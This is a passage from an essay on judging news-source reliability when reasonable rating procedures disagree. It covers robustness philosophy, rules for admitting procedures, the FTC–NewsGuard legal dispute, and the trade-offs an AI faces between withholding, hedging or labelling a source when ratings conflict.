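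Harris accepts the account for experiments like these but thinks it fails for many scientific models. Molecules explain why dust moves in a dish, but the effectiveness of a real vaccine explains why a simulated one works in a computer model only if the model is also a good guide to reality. She thinks the account can't be applied when the models make incompatible assumptions about the system they describe. She compares the problem to reading a bathroom scale, where the number depends on both the person's weight and whether the scale works. A language model's rating likewise depends on both the outlet and the model's ability to judge it, and ten more ratings from similar models are little evidence of that ability.

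Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, a paper forthcoming in a philosophy journal, defends a more modest benefit. His main example is the Volterra principle, that a poison which kills predators and prey alike will leave more prey and fewer predators. Modellers first derived this result R from a core assumption C, about how the two species affect each other, together with auxiliary assumptions. One of these, A₁, was that prey can't hide. Later they derived it again with prey that can:

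C, A₁, A₂, A₃ → R

C, A₁′, A₂, A₃ → R

Under Lehtinen's rules, the modeller should become more confident that R depends on C, which appears in both derivations, and stop believing that R depends on A₁. This is a real gain only if the modeller had seriously suspected that R depended on A₁. Lehtinen therefore criticises Schupbach's formal proof for assuming that the next detection is almost certain if the favoured hypothesis is true. He argues that anyone that sure of the outcome already thought the change irrelevant and learns almost nothing from it.

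McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected in 2025 that what follows from a set of assumptions is a matter of logic, and that learning a logical truth can't change an ideal reasoner's probabilities. Lehtinen answers that real modellers don't know all the consequences of their assumptions, so they can learn from working them out. He agrees with Orzack and Sober that working them out isn't empirical support by itself. In *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness* (2016), he had granted that their argument is correct as far as direct evidence goes. But robustness can still pass evidence along. If accuracy marks had predicted well which papers would later retract stories, and the Courier's lead over the Ledger followed from its accuracy mark under every weighting, the marks' predictive success would lend the lead some support.

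Lehtinen also concedes that a false assumption shared by every derivation may produce the result. For language models, the obvious candidate is their training text. Changing the prompt can show that a rating doesn't depend on the wording, and switching to another company's model can show that it doesn't depend on one firm's methods. Neither check rules out an error that came from many web pages repeating the same mistake about a newspaper.

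### Evidence and neutrality

Agreement between rating procedures is evidence of the truth only if the procedures go wrong in different ways. Agreement can also show that a conclusion doesn't favour one side of a dispute. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the procedures err independently, as long as they include each side's own.

If a liberal and a conservative each have a list of unreliable news outlets, and a newspaper called the Ledger is on both, the conservative can't complain that the analyst used a liberal list, because his own list includes the paper too. If both entries were copied from one careless blog, as entries in some fake-news lists were copied from other lists, the overlap would be poor evidence that the Ledger is unreliable, but the verdict would still be neutral between the liberal and the conservative. If a hundred language models rated the paper unreliable, that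 would not answer the conservative's complaint unless he accepted at least one of them as a fair judge.

The Republican-only ratings in the study of suspended Twitter accounts served this second purpose well, even though raters from both parties distrusted unfamiliar sites.

Including each side's real opinions can leave an analyst with few rankings that all the ratings support. In Wenzel Neves's table, Republicans' trust in the American outlets has a correlation of −0.47 with MBFC's ratings. That figure is imprecise because it covers only 27 outlets, but it suggests that the two orders disagree on more pairs of outlets than they agree on. Republicans in Pennycook and Rand's experiments did trust mainstream outlets more than fake-news sites, but the survey in Wenzel Neves's table covered well-known outlets, where the parties have more to disagree about.

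A language model can be told to rate news sources as a Republican would, which avoids the expense of asking Republicans. Yang and Menczer averaged the ratings a model gave in Democratic, Independent and Republican roles, and the average was about as close to experts' ratings as the Independent role's ratings alone. But they compared the role-played ratings only with experts' ratings, not with those of actual Republicans. A model playing a Republican may rate sources the way Democrats imagine Republicans would, since its training data includes much of what each party has written about the other. Its ratings can replace Republicans' ratings only if Republicans recognise them as their own.

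## Who decides which procedures are reasonable

Someone has to put Republicans' ratings, or a language model's imitation of them, on the list of admitted procedures before they can count. Critics can make the same complaint about this choice that they made about fixed rules. Admitting a procedure means judging that it separates reliable sources from unreliable ones well enough to count, so an analyst who wanted to avoid judging newspapers must instead judge the people and formulas that rate them. She can defend her list with a rule of admission, such as "include every procedure in published use", but critics can ask why she chose that rule. They can question each further answer in the same way, which philosophers call a regress.

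The critics are right that someone always has to choose which procedures count as reasonable. How much that choice matters depends on what a biased chooser could do with it, and the strict rule limits this more than one might expect.

### Adding and removing procedures

Let P be the admitted procedures, Q a longer list that includes all of P, and C any conclusion. Assume that no procedure contradicts itself.

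1. If C holds under everything in Q, it holds under everything in P, so adding procedures never makes a new conclusion robust.
2. If C holds under everything in P, its opposite holds under nothing in P and so can't hold under everything in Q, which means that adding procedures never reverses a conclusion.

Suppose an analyst could rate three fictional newspapers by their marks for corrections, their accuracy over five years, or readers' votes. The Courier and the Ledger have the same marks as before, and the Beacon is new.

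| Procedure | Courier | Ledger | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Five-year accuracy | 75 | 60 | 65 |
| Readers' votes | 40 | 45 | 70 |

If she accepts only corrections and accuracy, the Courier ranks above both other papers, while the Ledger and the Beacon stay unranked against each other. If she also accepts readers' votes, no paper ranks above another.

A designer who wants to promote the Beacon therefore has to remove a procedure. If she drops the corrections mark, the Beacon ranks above the Ledger under both remaining procedures. A rival who keeps only the corrections mark gets the opposite order. Similarly, either the New York Times or the Chicago Tribune could come out ahead, depending on which set of expert ratings is dropped. Replacing one procedure with another can also reverse a ranking, because it removes the original procedure.

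The strict rule prevents a biased chooser from adding procedures until a false claim looks robust, but it also lets any admitted procedure block a conclusion. Protecting a paper from criticism is therefore easier, since one procedure that favors the paper is enough. Blocking a conclusion can also harm people. If the blocked conclusion is that an online pharmacy is an unreliable source on insulin doses, patients may be harmed.

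An analyst can make both tricks easier to spot by publishing, next to each claim, the procedures that contradict it. For the claim that the Courier ranks above the Ledger, the only such procedure is readers' votes. A reader who thinks votes are worthless can exclude them and see that the claim is robust across the remaining procedures. He doesn't have to accept the analyst's choice of procedures, as long as she ran the ones he cares about.

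### Copies and votes

Neither line of the proof works for a rule of accepting whatever conclusion a given share of procedures supports. Suppose six of ten procedures imply that the Ledger is unreliable and four imply that it is reliable. Under a majority rule, the conclusion is that it is unreliable. The Ledger's owner then takes one of the four, changes a weight from 30 percent to 31, 32 and 33, and submits the results as three new procedures. The count is now seven to six in the paper's favour, so the conclusion reverses even though no one has learned anything about the paper.

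A higher threshold makes this more laborious but doesn't prevent it. If a of n procedures support a conclusion and the rule requires a share s, the number of supporting copies someone has to add is:

k = (s × n − a) / (1 − s)

If six of ten procedures support a conclusion and the threshold is 90 percent, the number of supporting procedures that must be added to reach it is k = (9 − 6)/0.1 = 30. Writing thirty rating scales by hand would take months, but rewording a language model's prompt thirty times takes a few minutes.

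The natural fix is to group near-copies into families and give each family one vote, but somebody has to decide which procedures belong to the same family. The five fake-news lists in Bozarth's study could count as five families, or as fewer because some compilers copied from others, and that choice can change the share of votes a conclusion gets.

An analyst who uses a share rule therefore has to know which procedures are really separate. That seems harder to establish in public than whether a procedure is bad, because raters don't always disclose what they borrowed.

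### Four rules of admission

An analyst could admit every procedure that someone has published and used for real work. Steegen's team did something close to this by taking options from the original researchers' own papers. Outsiders can check whether a procedure was in use, and the analyst can't invent one to get the result she wants. People who disagree about politics could probably share this rule, since they wouldn't have to praise the other side's ratings.

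But the rule lets in bad procedures, including trial scales that their own developers had replaced. Publishing a list of websites is also easy, so anyone who knew the rule could publish one to get a veto. The analyst still has to judge how much use is enough. Her set of procedures also depends on who publishes ratings. If most people who rate news for a living share an outlook, the published procedures will tend to reflect it.

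The disputants can first agree on some sources that are plainly good and some that are plainly bad, and the analyst then admits only procedures that sort these undisputed cases correctly. This quickly rules out nonsensical procedures. A procedure that labels at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten such cases right, and one that ranks sources in reverse fails at once.

A procedure can pass a test on easy cases and still be unfair on hard ones. If a rater secretly subtracts 20 points from every conservative outlet and the passing score is 60, an excellent conservative outlet drops from 95 to 75 and still passes. A very poor one fails either way, so the rater makes no mistakes on the test. But every conservative outlet that deserved between 60 and 79 now fails. The disputants could catch this by comparing scores instead of pass/fail labels, but they would first have to agree on what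 the scores should be.

People who disagree about which procedures are reasonable can share the rule as long as they agree on some cases. In Lin's table, even quite different experts rank the same four newspapers above the other six outlets. The analyst still has to choose the pass mark, and the rule is a minimum requirement that doesn't guarantee fairness.

A procedure could count as reasonable if any party to the dispute accepts it, so each side could nominate the procedures it trusts. This rule fits the aim of neutrality best, because nobody can complain that a robust conclusion came only from an opponent's raters. The disputants would also agree to it most readily, at least until they had to settle who counts as a party. A supplement company is a party to a dispute about supplements, and it has a reason to nominate a procedure that never criticises supplement websites.

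Parties can't make a favourite conclusion robust by nominating procedures strategically, as the proof shows, but they can leave no robust conclusions at all. Suppose each new party's procedure has an 80 percent chance of preserving any given conclusion, independently of the others. After ten parties, about 11 percent of the original conclusions would remain (0.8¹⁰). Requiring parties to nominate procedures before they see any results would help, as would requiring each to apply its procedure to its own side's outlets, but neither precaution would stop a party that mainly wants the AI to say nothing.

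**No known inferiority.** Del Giudice and Gangestad's guide to multiverse analysis offers the most careful version of this rule. They call options equivalent if there is good reason to think they do the job equally well, non-equivalent if there is good reason to think they don't, and uncertain if the analyst can't tell. They warn that adding worse options to a comparison can hide a real effect among poorly justified alternatives. A bad procedure does the same thing under the strict rule.

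They describe three ways for options to be non-equivalent, and each has a counterpart in rating sources:

- One option may measure the intended quality less well, or measure something else. A mark for naming owners is a poor measure of whether a paper's stories are true.
- The options may estimate different effects. The Gazette's record on all claims and its record on hard claims answer different questions, so a conflict between them isn't a disagreement.
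- One option may be less precise. If a paper gets 80 percent of its claims right, a sample of 16 checked claims has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and a sample of 400 has one of 2 points.

The last kind is mostly arithmetic, so opponents can settle it together, but it can still leave the choice uncertain. The 400 claims may come from five years and the 16 from the past year. If the newspaper has changed editors in that time, the 16 may be more relevant, even though they give a less precise record. The first kind is much harder to agree on, because it depends on what people mean by reliability.

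For uncertain choices, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend making the comparison deliberately exploratory. An analyst of sources could keep a core list of equivalent procedures and a wide list that adds the uncertain ones. Because the wide list includes the core list, any conclusion that holds under every procedure on the wide list also holds under every procedure on the core list, and she can assert it firmly. If a conclusion holds only on the core list, she can name the procedures that would overturn it.

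### How far the regress goes

In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009), the philosopher Jacob Stegenga questioned how useful agreement between methods is in practice. He accepted that such agreement is valuable when it occurs, but argued that evidence from several methods is often discordant. One of his examples is whether influenza spreads mainly through the air or by contact, a question on which different kinds of study pointed different ways. Discordant results may contradict each other, or they may come in such different terms that nobody can say whether they conflict. Science Feedback faced this second problem when it turned *Courrier International*'s descriptions of newspapers into numbers.

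Stegenga's point bears on the regress because reaching a verdict from discordant evidence requires a method for weighing it, and people can dispute that method too. The strict rule avoids the weighing by giving no verdict when the evidence conflicts. This is an advantage for neutrality, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide today.

A small case can show whether the regress continues. The Courier and the Ledger had 12 procedures, and a chooser could admit any non-empty group of them, so there are 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 possible lists.

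| Claim | Lists that make it robust | Lists that make its opposite robust | Lists that leave it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Courier ranks above the Ledger | 4,095 | 0 | 0 |
| The Courier is reliable | 127 | 31 | 3,937 |

For the ranking, the regress ends as far as these 12 procedures go. Two people can disagree completely about which of them to admit, and about the rule for admitting them, and still have to accept the same order. For the label, it shrinks. Fewer than 4 percent of the lists produce any verdict on the Courier, and the rest produce silence. (A biased chooser wouldn't pick a list at random, of course. She would go straight to one of the 127 or one of the 31.)

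The regress continues for procedures outside the 12. A critic may say that all of them miss something important, such as whether a paper ignores stories that embarrass its owner. But he then has to describe a procedure that counts this, apply it to both papers and show that it puts the Ledger ahead. If it doesn't, the ranking stands whether or not his procedure should be included. If it does, the argument is about whether that one procedure is any good. That is still a judgment about reliability, but a much smaller one than whose sources to trust, and both sides can see what depends on it.

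This works only if both sides accept some common test of a procedure. If one side holds that any procedure that rates its outlets poorly is biased for that reason alone, no rule for admitting procedures will satisfy both sides, and the strict rule will leave the analyst with almost nothing to assert.

### The dispute over NewsGuard

The argument about who may rate the news has reached the US courts. NewsGuard, whose scores Lasser's and Lin's teams used, was started in 2018 by Steven Brill, the founder of Court TV, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of the Wall Street Journal. It sells its ratings to advertisers, consumers and AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026).

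Newsmax, a conservative network whose website NewsGuard scored 20 out of 100, says Brill is a Democratic activist who set up the company to cut off conservative media's advertising, according to WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026). Brendan Carr, who heads the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, said in 2024 that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. Carr's and Ferguson's statements appear in U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

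NewsGuard could choose its outlets unfairly, apply its criteria unevenly, or use criteria that favor one side. Advertisers could also misuse fair ratings. Each of these charges needs different evidence.

#### What the ratings show

Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, who warned about NewsGuard's two-way labels, also tested the charge of bias in the same study. They examined ratings of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries and found no evidence of bias against conservative outlets, according to an announcement by the Complexity Science Hub (2025), a research centre in Vienna. NewsGuard picks most sites by web traffic. When the team checked by hand in the United States, Britain and Germany, they found that the database missed almost no news sites with substantial traffic, and that the missing ones had no consistent political lean.

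This answers the charge of unfair selection well, but it is less complete on the scores. Right-leaning US sources did score especially low. Lühring explains that small partisan sites often lack the editorial practices and openness that NewsGuard's criteria reward, and says their trustworthiness is objectively lower by those criteria. A conservative who thinks the criteria reward professional manners more than truth could accept all of her figures and still object.

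The team also points to Lin's finding that NewsGuard's scores agree with other experts' ratings, but this agreement can't rebut a charge that experts in general share NewsGuard's outlook. The two studies also aren't fully independent, because Jana Lasser worked on both.

Individual scores give Ferguson's charge little support. Truthdig's *Trump's FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* cites Wall Street Journal figures that put Fox News at 69.5, the left-leaning channel MS NOW at 49.5, the conservative *National Review* at 92.5 and CNN at 80. Fox News scored 57 in Lin's table, so it has since crossed NewsGuard's threshold of 60. But Ferguson spoke in 2024, when the scores may have been different, and examples chosen by a newspaper can't replace a full comparison.

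Under the strict rule, NewsGuard's critics would gain nothing by having it removed. A robust conclusion stays robust when a procedure is removed, and Newsmax scores below 0.60 on all five of the other sets in Lin's table. To stop an analyst from calling Newsmax unreliable, the critics would need to get a new procedure admitted that rates it well. Even then, the analyst would draw no conclusion about Newsmax, and could not call it reliable while any of the other sets remained. Removal matters far more to an advertiser or an AI developer who relies on NewsGuard alone.

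#### What the government did

In May 2025 the FTC demanded records from NewsGuard going back to 2018, including its methods and communications. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages. In January 2026 it asked the FTC to cancel the demand, and it sued the next month. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) argues that the FTC designed the demand to "burden and bleed" the company, and that officials have no right to correct the balance of private speech.

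The FTC refused to cancel the demand in March. Ferguson wrote in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that NewsGuard was one of 17 recipients and that the investigation concerned whether advertising agencies had illegally agreed to use the same lists of unsuitable publishers. He assumed, without deciding, that some of NewsGuard's work is protected speech. On this account, NewsGuard may rate outlets however it likes, and the offence is competitors agreeing to use one standard.

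The FTC and eight states made that case in April against three large agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The FTC's *Complaint* (2026) also objects to the ratings. It names NewsGuard among groups that classified "disfavored opinions" as misinformation and then lobbied the industry to deny money to sites that published them. The FTC announced that the three agencies had settled and a judge had approved the orders. It later said that an order for Havas had put all six large agencies under such terms. Those six handled about 52 percent of US advertising purchases in 2023.

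The FTC's *Decision and Order* of September 2025 allowed the advertising agency Omnicom to buy its rival IPG, with conditions. For ten years, Omnicom may not direct advertising on its own initiative based on political viewpoint, judgments about whether news is true, or whether an outlet follows journalistic standards set by a third party. A client may still order a list of outlets built on those grounds, but Omnicom may not offer that list to another client. Omnicom settled without admitting it had broken the law.

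In mid-April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demand to NewsGuard, telling the court that the settlement had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard" (The Washington Times, 2026). NewsGuard replied that the settlement made things worse, because it kept more agencies from buying its ratings. Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to block the FTC's measures while the case continues. NewsGuard's lawyer told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that the judge refused because the company had not shown irreparable harm, and that it may ask again. NewsGuard appealed at once, and a federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 6 October 2026. *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the judges questioned the company's lawyer about what harm it had suffered. The case is still open.

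These orders settle only who may choose a procedure for this purpose. They take the choice from the agencies and leave it to each advertiser. That makes it harder for any one party to bias the whole market, but advertisers who want a common standard can reach one only by separately making the same choice. The rulings don't decide whether NewsGuard's ratings are fair, since a court could find that the FTC retaliated against a biased rater or that it acted lawfully against a fair rater's customers.

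The orders could affect comparisons of ratings too. If NewsGuard lost enough customers to close, an analyst who accepts only procedures in current use would have to drop NewsGuard's. Her list of robust conclusions could then grow, even though fewer raters were checking the news.

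## What an AI can do when reasonable procedures disagree

Someone who asks an AI about a newspaper usually can't wait for courts and analysts to settle whose ratings count. If every admitted procedure gives the same answer, the AI can give that answer. If the procedures conflict, it has at least six options: withhold an answer, report the range of results, answer conditionally, average the results, use the asker's own procedure, or use a default its developer declared in advance.

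The question "Is the Courier reliable?" shows how these options differ. The 12 procedures gave this invented newspaper six scores (50, 50, 69, 71, 75 and 80), and it passed under 7 of the 12.

Before choosing an option, the AI should check whether the person asking needs a label. Someone deciding between the Courier and the Ledger only needs to know which is better, and the Courier ranks higher under all 12 procedures.

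### Six answers to one question

| Option | Answer about the Courier |
|---|---|
| Withhold | "Reasonable ways of rating it conflict, so I won't label it." |
| Report the range | "It scores between 50 and 80, depending on the method." |
| Answer conditionally | "If good marks can make up for bad ones, it scores 69 to 80. If its worst mark decides, it scores 50." |
| Average | "It scores about 66." |
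| Use the asker's procedure | "By the standard you described, it scores 80 and passes." |
| Use a declared default | "My standard method gives it 71, just above the pass mark of 70." |

An AI that withholds the label asserts only that the procedures conflict, which the Courier's admirers and critics can both accept. But whoever chose the procedures also determined when the AI withholds a label. Withholding suits people who can wait for more evidence or would be badly hurt by a wrong label. It helps more if the AI explains why, because otherwise the asker can't tell whether the paper is disputed or the AI knows nothing about it.

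The range is also hard to dispute once people accept the list of procedures. Copying a procedure doesn't change the range, and adding a new one can widen it but never narrow it. The range helps a reader who has her own threshold if that threshold falls outside it. The Courier passes if she requires 45 and fails if she requires 85, but she learns little if she requires 60. She may also take the middle of the range, 65, as the best guess, although no procedure gave the Courier a score between 50 and 69.

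Each half of the conditional answer is arithmetic, so people who disagree about the Courier can accept both. The AI still has to judge which conditions to mention, because twelve would be too many to read. One fair method is to mention the choice that changes the label most often. The Courier passes under none of the 4 procedures that use its lowest mark and under 7 of the 8 that use a weighted sum. Raising the threshold from 60 to 70 only reduces its passes from 4 in 6 to 3 in 6. "If you weigh corrections heavily, then..." would therefore be a poor opening, since the weights matter much less here than whether a good mark can offset a bad one.

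Conditional answers work well for people who know what they care about. But a reader who has never thought about whether an honest newspaper can have a secretive owner may feel that the AI has left her to answer her own question.

Averaging the six scores gives her a single number, 65.8, which none of the procedures produced. If she weighted the two scoring rules equally, regardless of how many procedures use each, the average would be 61.9. Averaging therefore requires deciding which procedures count as separate, as it did for the sets of expert ratings. It suits a researcher who needs a score for each of ten thousand sites and can tolerate errors on some of them.

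In the fifth row, the asker has told the AI to use the past year's record, weights of 60, 20 and 20 percent, and a threshold of 70. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) discusses a broader version of this option called reflective neutrality, which matches each user with a system that shares their leaning. The paper rates it well for usefulness, clarity and user control, but poorly for safety and fairness.

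Few people have written down a procedure for rating newspapers, so the AI usually has to ask what theirs is or guess. It also has to decide what to do if the procedure is bad. If someone judges a paper's reliability by whether it agrees with them, applying that test will only return their own opinions. Using a person's own procedure works best when their standard is already fixed, as it is for a Cochrane reviewer who has to use RoB 2.

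A declared default brings back all the choices that critics of fixed procedures object to, but everyone who asks gets the same answer and can see which method produced it. Most users will probably never change the default, so whoever sets it has a lot of influence. A default suits quick questions where little is at stake, and cases where answers about different papers have to be comparable. The Courier's score of 71 is so close to the threshold that the AI should add that slightly different weights would reverse the label.

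### A caveat or silence

The same problem arises for single claims. Suppose, in another invented example, that someone asks whether a story in the Courier is true. One reasonable procedure gives it a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.7. The AI can assert the story plainly, assert it with a caveat or stay silent, and the asker's payoffs are:

| | Story is true | Story is false |
|---|---|---|
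| Plain assertion | 3 | −10 |
| Assertion with a caveat | 2 | −1 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 |

The caveat makes a true story slightly less useful and a false one much less harmful. If p is the probability that the story is true, the expected payoff is 3p − 10(1 − p) for asserting the story plainly and 2p − (1 − p) for adding the caveat. An option's regret is how far its expected payoff falls below that of the best option under the same procedure.

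| | p = 0.3 | p = 0.7 | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | −6.1 | −0.9 | −6.1 | 6.1 |
| Assertion with a caveat | −0.1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |

Plain assertion ranks below silence under both procedures, so the AI can rule it out without knowing which procedure is right.

The choice between silence and the caveat is harder. If the AI picks the option with the best worst case, it stays silent (0 against −0.1). If it picks the one with the smallest maximum regret, it uses the caveat (0.1 against 1.1). Averaging the two probabilities also favours the caveat, which is worth 0.5 when p is 0.5. So a developer who has admitted both procedures and fixed the payoffs still has to choose a decision rule, and her choice changes what the AI does.

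With these numbers, the case for the caveat looks stronger. Silence avoids an expected loss of 0.1 under one procedure but gives up an expected gain of 1.1 under the other. A small change in the lower estimate would also remove the conflict. The caveat beats silence whenever p is above one third, so if the lower estimate had been 0.34, the caveat would have been the best option under both procedures and all three decision rules. Plain assertion is best only when p is above 0.9.

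OpenAI (2025) ranks the same five outcomes in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The payoffs above follow that order, but other payoffs in the same order can lead to different choices. If the payoff for a false story with a caveat were −0.5 instead of −1, the caveat would beat silence under both procedures. If it were −9, silence would beat the caveat under both.

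Someone therefore has to judge how much worse one outcome is than another. OpenAI sensibly tells its models to be more open about their uncertainty when a mistake could do more harm, but the model still has to estimate the harm.

### Whether hedging avoids the value judgment

Philosophers were debating hedged answers long before AI developers faced the question. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, list Betz (2013) among the critics who think scientists can escape Rudner's argument from inductive risk by not fully accepting any conclusion. On their view, scientists can report probabilities, degrees of uncertainty or other qualified claims, and leave the value judgments to whoever uses the reports.

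For example, the AI can report the range of 50 to 80 for the Courier without first weighing how bad a mistake would be, because anyone can check the sums once the 12 procedures are specified. Each reader can then apply her own threshold.

In *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (2019), MacGillivray defends a similar position for risk assessors, who estimate dangers such as the toxicity of a chemical. He accepts that values shape which risks people study and what they do about them, but he wants assessors to keep values out of the core work of weighing evidence, estimating quantities and selecting models. Citing Betz and others, he recommends that assessors who are unsure which model to use run several, test how sensitive the results are to uncertain inputs, and put the results into a formal decision analysis that makes the values explicit.

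In the example of the Courier's story, the AI would report the probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the asker would supply the payoffs. A newspaper editor and a man making small talk could use the same two numbers and reach different decisions, and the AI wouldn't have to know what either stood to lose.

Rudner objected that stating a probability means accepting a claim about the probability. MacGillivray finds later versions of this objection unpersuasive, because uncertainty about a probability can be combined into a single probability. If an assessor thinks 0.3 and 0.7 are equally likely to be the right figure, her overall probability is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. She can also convey how firm that figure is by stating how much she expects new data to change it. MacGillivray describes this as standard practice in the climate assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

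Averaging the two figures works for one person who has a view on how likely each procedure is to be right, but it doesn't settle a dispute between people who trust different procedures. If someone gives the higher figure a weight of 80 percent, the overall probability becomes 0.62, and the two sides can argue about the weights just as they argued about the procedures. An AI that combines the two figures has chosen to average them, whether or not it says so.

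In their reply to MacGillivray, Hicks and colleagues make a broader objection. A good report has to be both reliable and informative, and these aims conflict. "The Courier scores between 0 and 100" can't be wrong, but it is useless. "The Courier scores between 69 and 80" is useful, but it leaves out the lowest-mark rule's score. To settle on 50 to 80, somebody has to decide how much risk of misleading people is worth taking in order to tell them something. Hicks and colleagues regard this trade-off as the core of the argument from inductive risk, so hedging can't avoid that argument.

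They don't think using several models avoids the problem either, since analysts must still decide "which models? how large a plurality?" A formal decision analysis also has to simplify, for example by measuring human health and economic output on one scale. The invented example simplified in the same way by reducing whatever the asker stood to gain or lose to payoffs of 3 and −10.

Hicks and colleagues are right that some judgment always remains, but an analyst can often find out how much it matters. Leaving out the lowest-mark rule raises the bottom of the Courier's range from 50 to 69. That matters a great deal to a reader whose threshold is 65 but not to one whose threshold is 45. Hedging therefore reduces the number of people whose decisions depend on the analyst's choices, though it can't reduce that number to zero.

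The two papers also disagree about who should make the remaining choices. MacGillivray credits Betz with the complaint that scientists have no special authority to decide which social consequences are desirable. He adds that regulators often have set rules for which evidence counts and which model to use, and that these rules make assessments more stable, consistent and transparent. He concedes that this at best moves the problem up to the institutions that write the rules, but he thinks they are better placed to handle it because they have more time, expertise and authority than individual analysts.

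Declaring a default likewise moves the problem from the single answer to the developer. A developer has time and expertise, but its authority is more doubtful than a regulator's. Hicks and colleagues suggest taking the values from the public, through elected representatives, legal mandates or direct participation in research. A developer could apply this remedy, for instance, by letting a varied panel of users decide how many reliable newspapers the AI may reject to keep out one unreliable one.

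MacGillivray doubts that such exercises reach the technical core of an assessment, since in practice they have mostly dealt with how to frame the question. Hicks and colleagues agree that this needs more work but don't think the difficulty is a reason to give up. They compare it to informed consent in medical research, which is often hard to apply. Institutions responded by creating ethics training and review boards rather than abandoning consent.

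### When the asker has to act

In the invented example, silence was worth exactly 0, which is plausible if the asker loses nothing by walking away. But suppose the Courier reports that the town's tap water is unsafe, and the asker is about to fill a baby's bottle. If the AI stays silent, she will still decide whether to use the water, based on what she already believed.

If having to guess leaves the asker 0.2 worse off on average and the other payoffs stay the same, silence is worth −0.2 under both procedures. The caveat is worth −0.1 under one and 1.1 under the other, so it is better than silence under both, and the decision rules no longer conflict. The same is true for any loss from silence above 0.1. A developer who worries mainly about headlines on false answers may never count that loss, because it falls on the asker.

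Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. In a dispute over newspapers, that is probably the paper the asker already reads. They add that refusing to answer could do harm, for example by keeping members of a minority from learning their rights. OpenAI similarly told its models in 2025 that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "is itself a form of agenda", because it implicitly endorses the status quo. These objections apply most strongly to a bare refusal. An AI that explains why the Courier's ratings conflict at least gives the asker information that might change her mind.

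Fisher and colleagues rate refusal well for safety, clarity and fairness, but poorly for usefulness and user control. They also warn that an AI is biased overall if it refuses questions from only one side of politics.

An AI can apply the same rule to every newspaper and still leave one side's papers unlabelled more often. Suppose the admitted procedures agree about 90 of the 100 papers that liberals read most and 60 of the 100 that conservatives read most. The strict rule leaves 10 of the liberal papers and 40 of the conservative papers unlabelled. This hurts conservative papers if most of the missing labels would have been favourable, and protects them if most would have been unfavourable. The unpublished notes on X create the same uncertainty about which side Community Notes favours.

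Instead of refusing a question, an AI can also avoid it by giving a related fact. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, an AI asked what share of a budget should go to schools could reply with the ages of the pupils. They point out that an evasive answer can still carry a bias. If the AI replies that schools currently get 30 percent, the asker may think it endorses that figure. An answer about the Courier that mentioned only its large circulation could mislead in the same way, because many people would take it as a compliment.

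*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2025) rejects influence as a test of bias, though some developers may prefer their AI to stay silent rather than influence anyone's opinions. If users move towards a political candidate after talking to a chatbot, that alone doesn't show bias, because better facts and arguments ought to persuade people. Whether the chatbot is biased depends on why they moved. A chatbot that could never change anyone's mind would have to avoid repeating any good argument. By this standard, an AI needn't hide the Courier's mark of 50 for openness about its owners just because some readers would cancel their subscriptions.

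### Developers' rules for contested questions

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec contains rules for several of the six options. On factual questions, models should rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where there are several perspectives, they should describe the significant ones fairly and give each attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. On most moral questions, they should explain the context without taking a side, though they should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

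These rules depend on knowing which sources are reliable, but the passage doesn't explain how to tell. A model may fall back on the reputations it absorbed in training, including the errors they share. How widely a view is accepted can also differ from how well the evidence supports it. If 80 percent of the public accept a view that 10 percent of the relevant studies support, a model could give that view anything from a sentence to most of the answer and still arguably follow the rule.

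The question about the Courier doesn't fit neatly into OpenAI's categories either, because it looks factual but part of the answer depends on how much a reader minds a secretive owner.

OpenAI's advice on uncertainty also makes MacGillivray's division of labour harder. OpenAI wanted its models, by default, to express uncertainty in ordinary phrases such as "I think" and to give percentages only when asked. Most people probably find this easier to read, but "I think" could cover both 0.6 and 0.95. In the invented example, 0.6 calls for a caveat and 0.95 for a plain assertion. An asker who wants to apply her own payoffs needs to know to ask for the number.

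OpenAI has been clearer about when a model may adopt the asker's point of view. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that only explicit instructions can override, so that any change is visible. OpenAI kept this principle when it reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users and developers may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one merely from what it thinks a person wants to hear.

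Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of users who have described themselves as committed Democrats and ask about a Supreme Court decision. They should get both sides' arguments unless they explicitly ask for a partisan reading. By the same reasoning, a Democrat and a Republican who ask whether the Courier is reliable should get the same answer, unless one of them supplies a procedure for rating sources.

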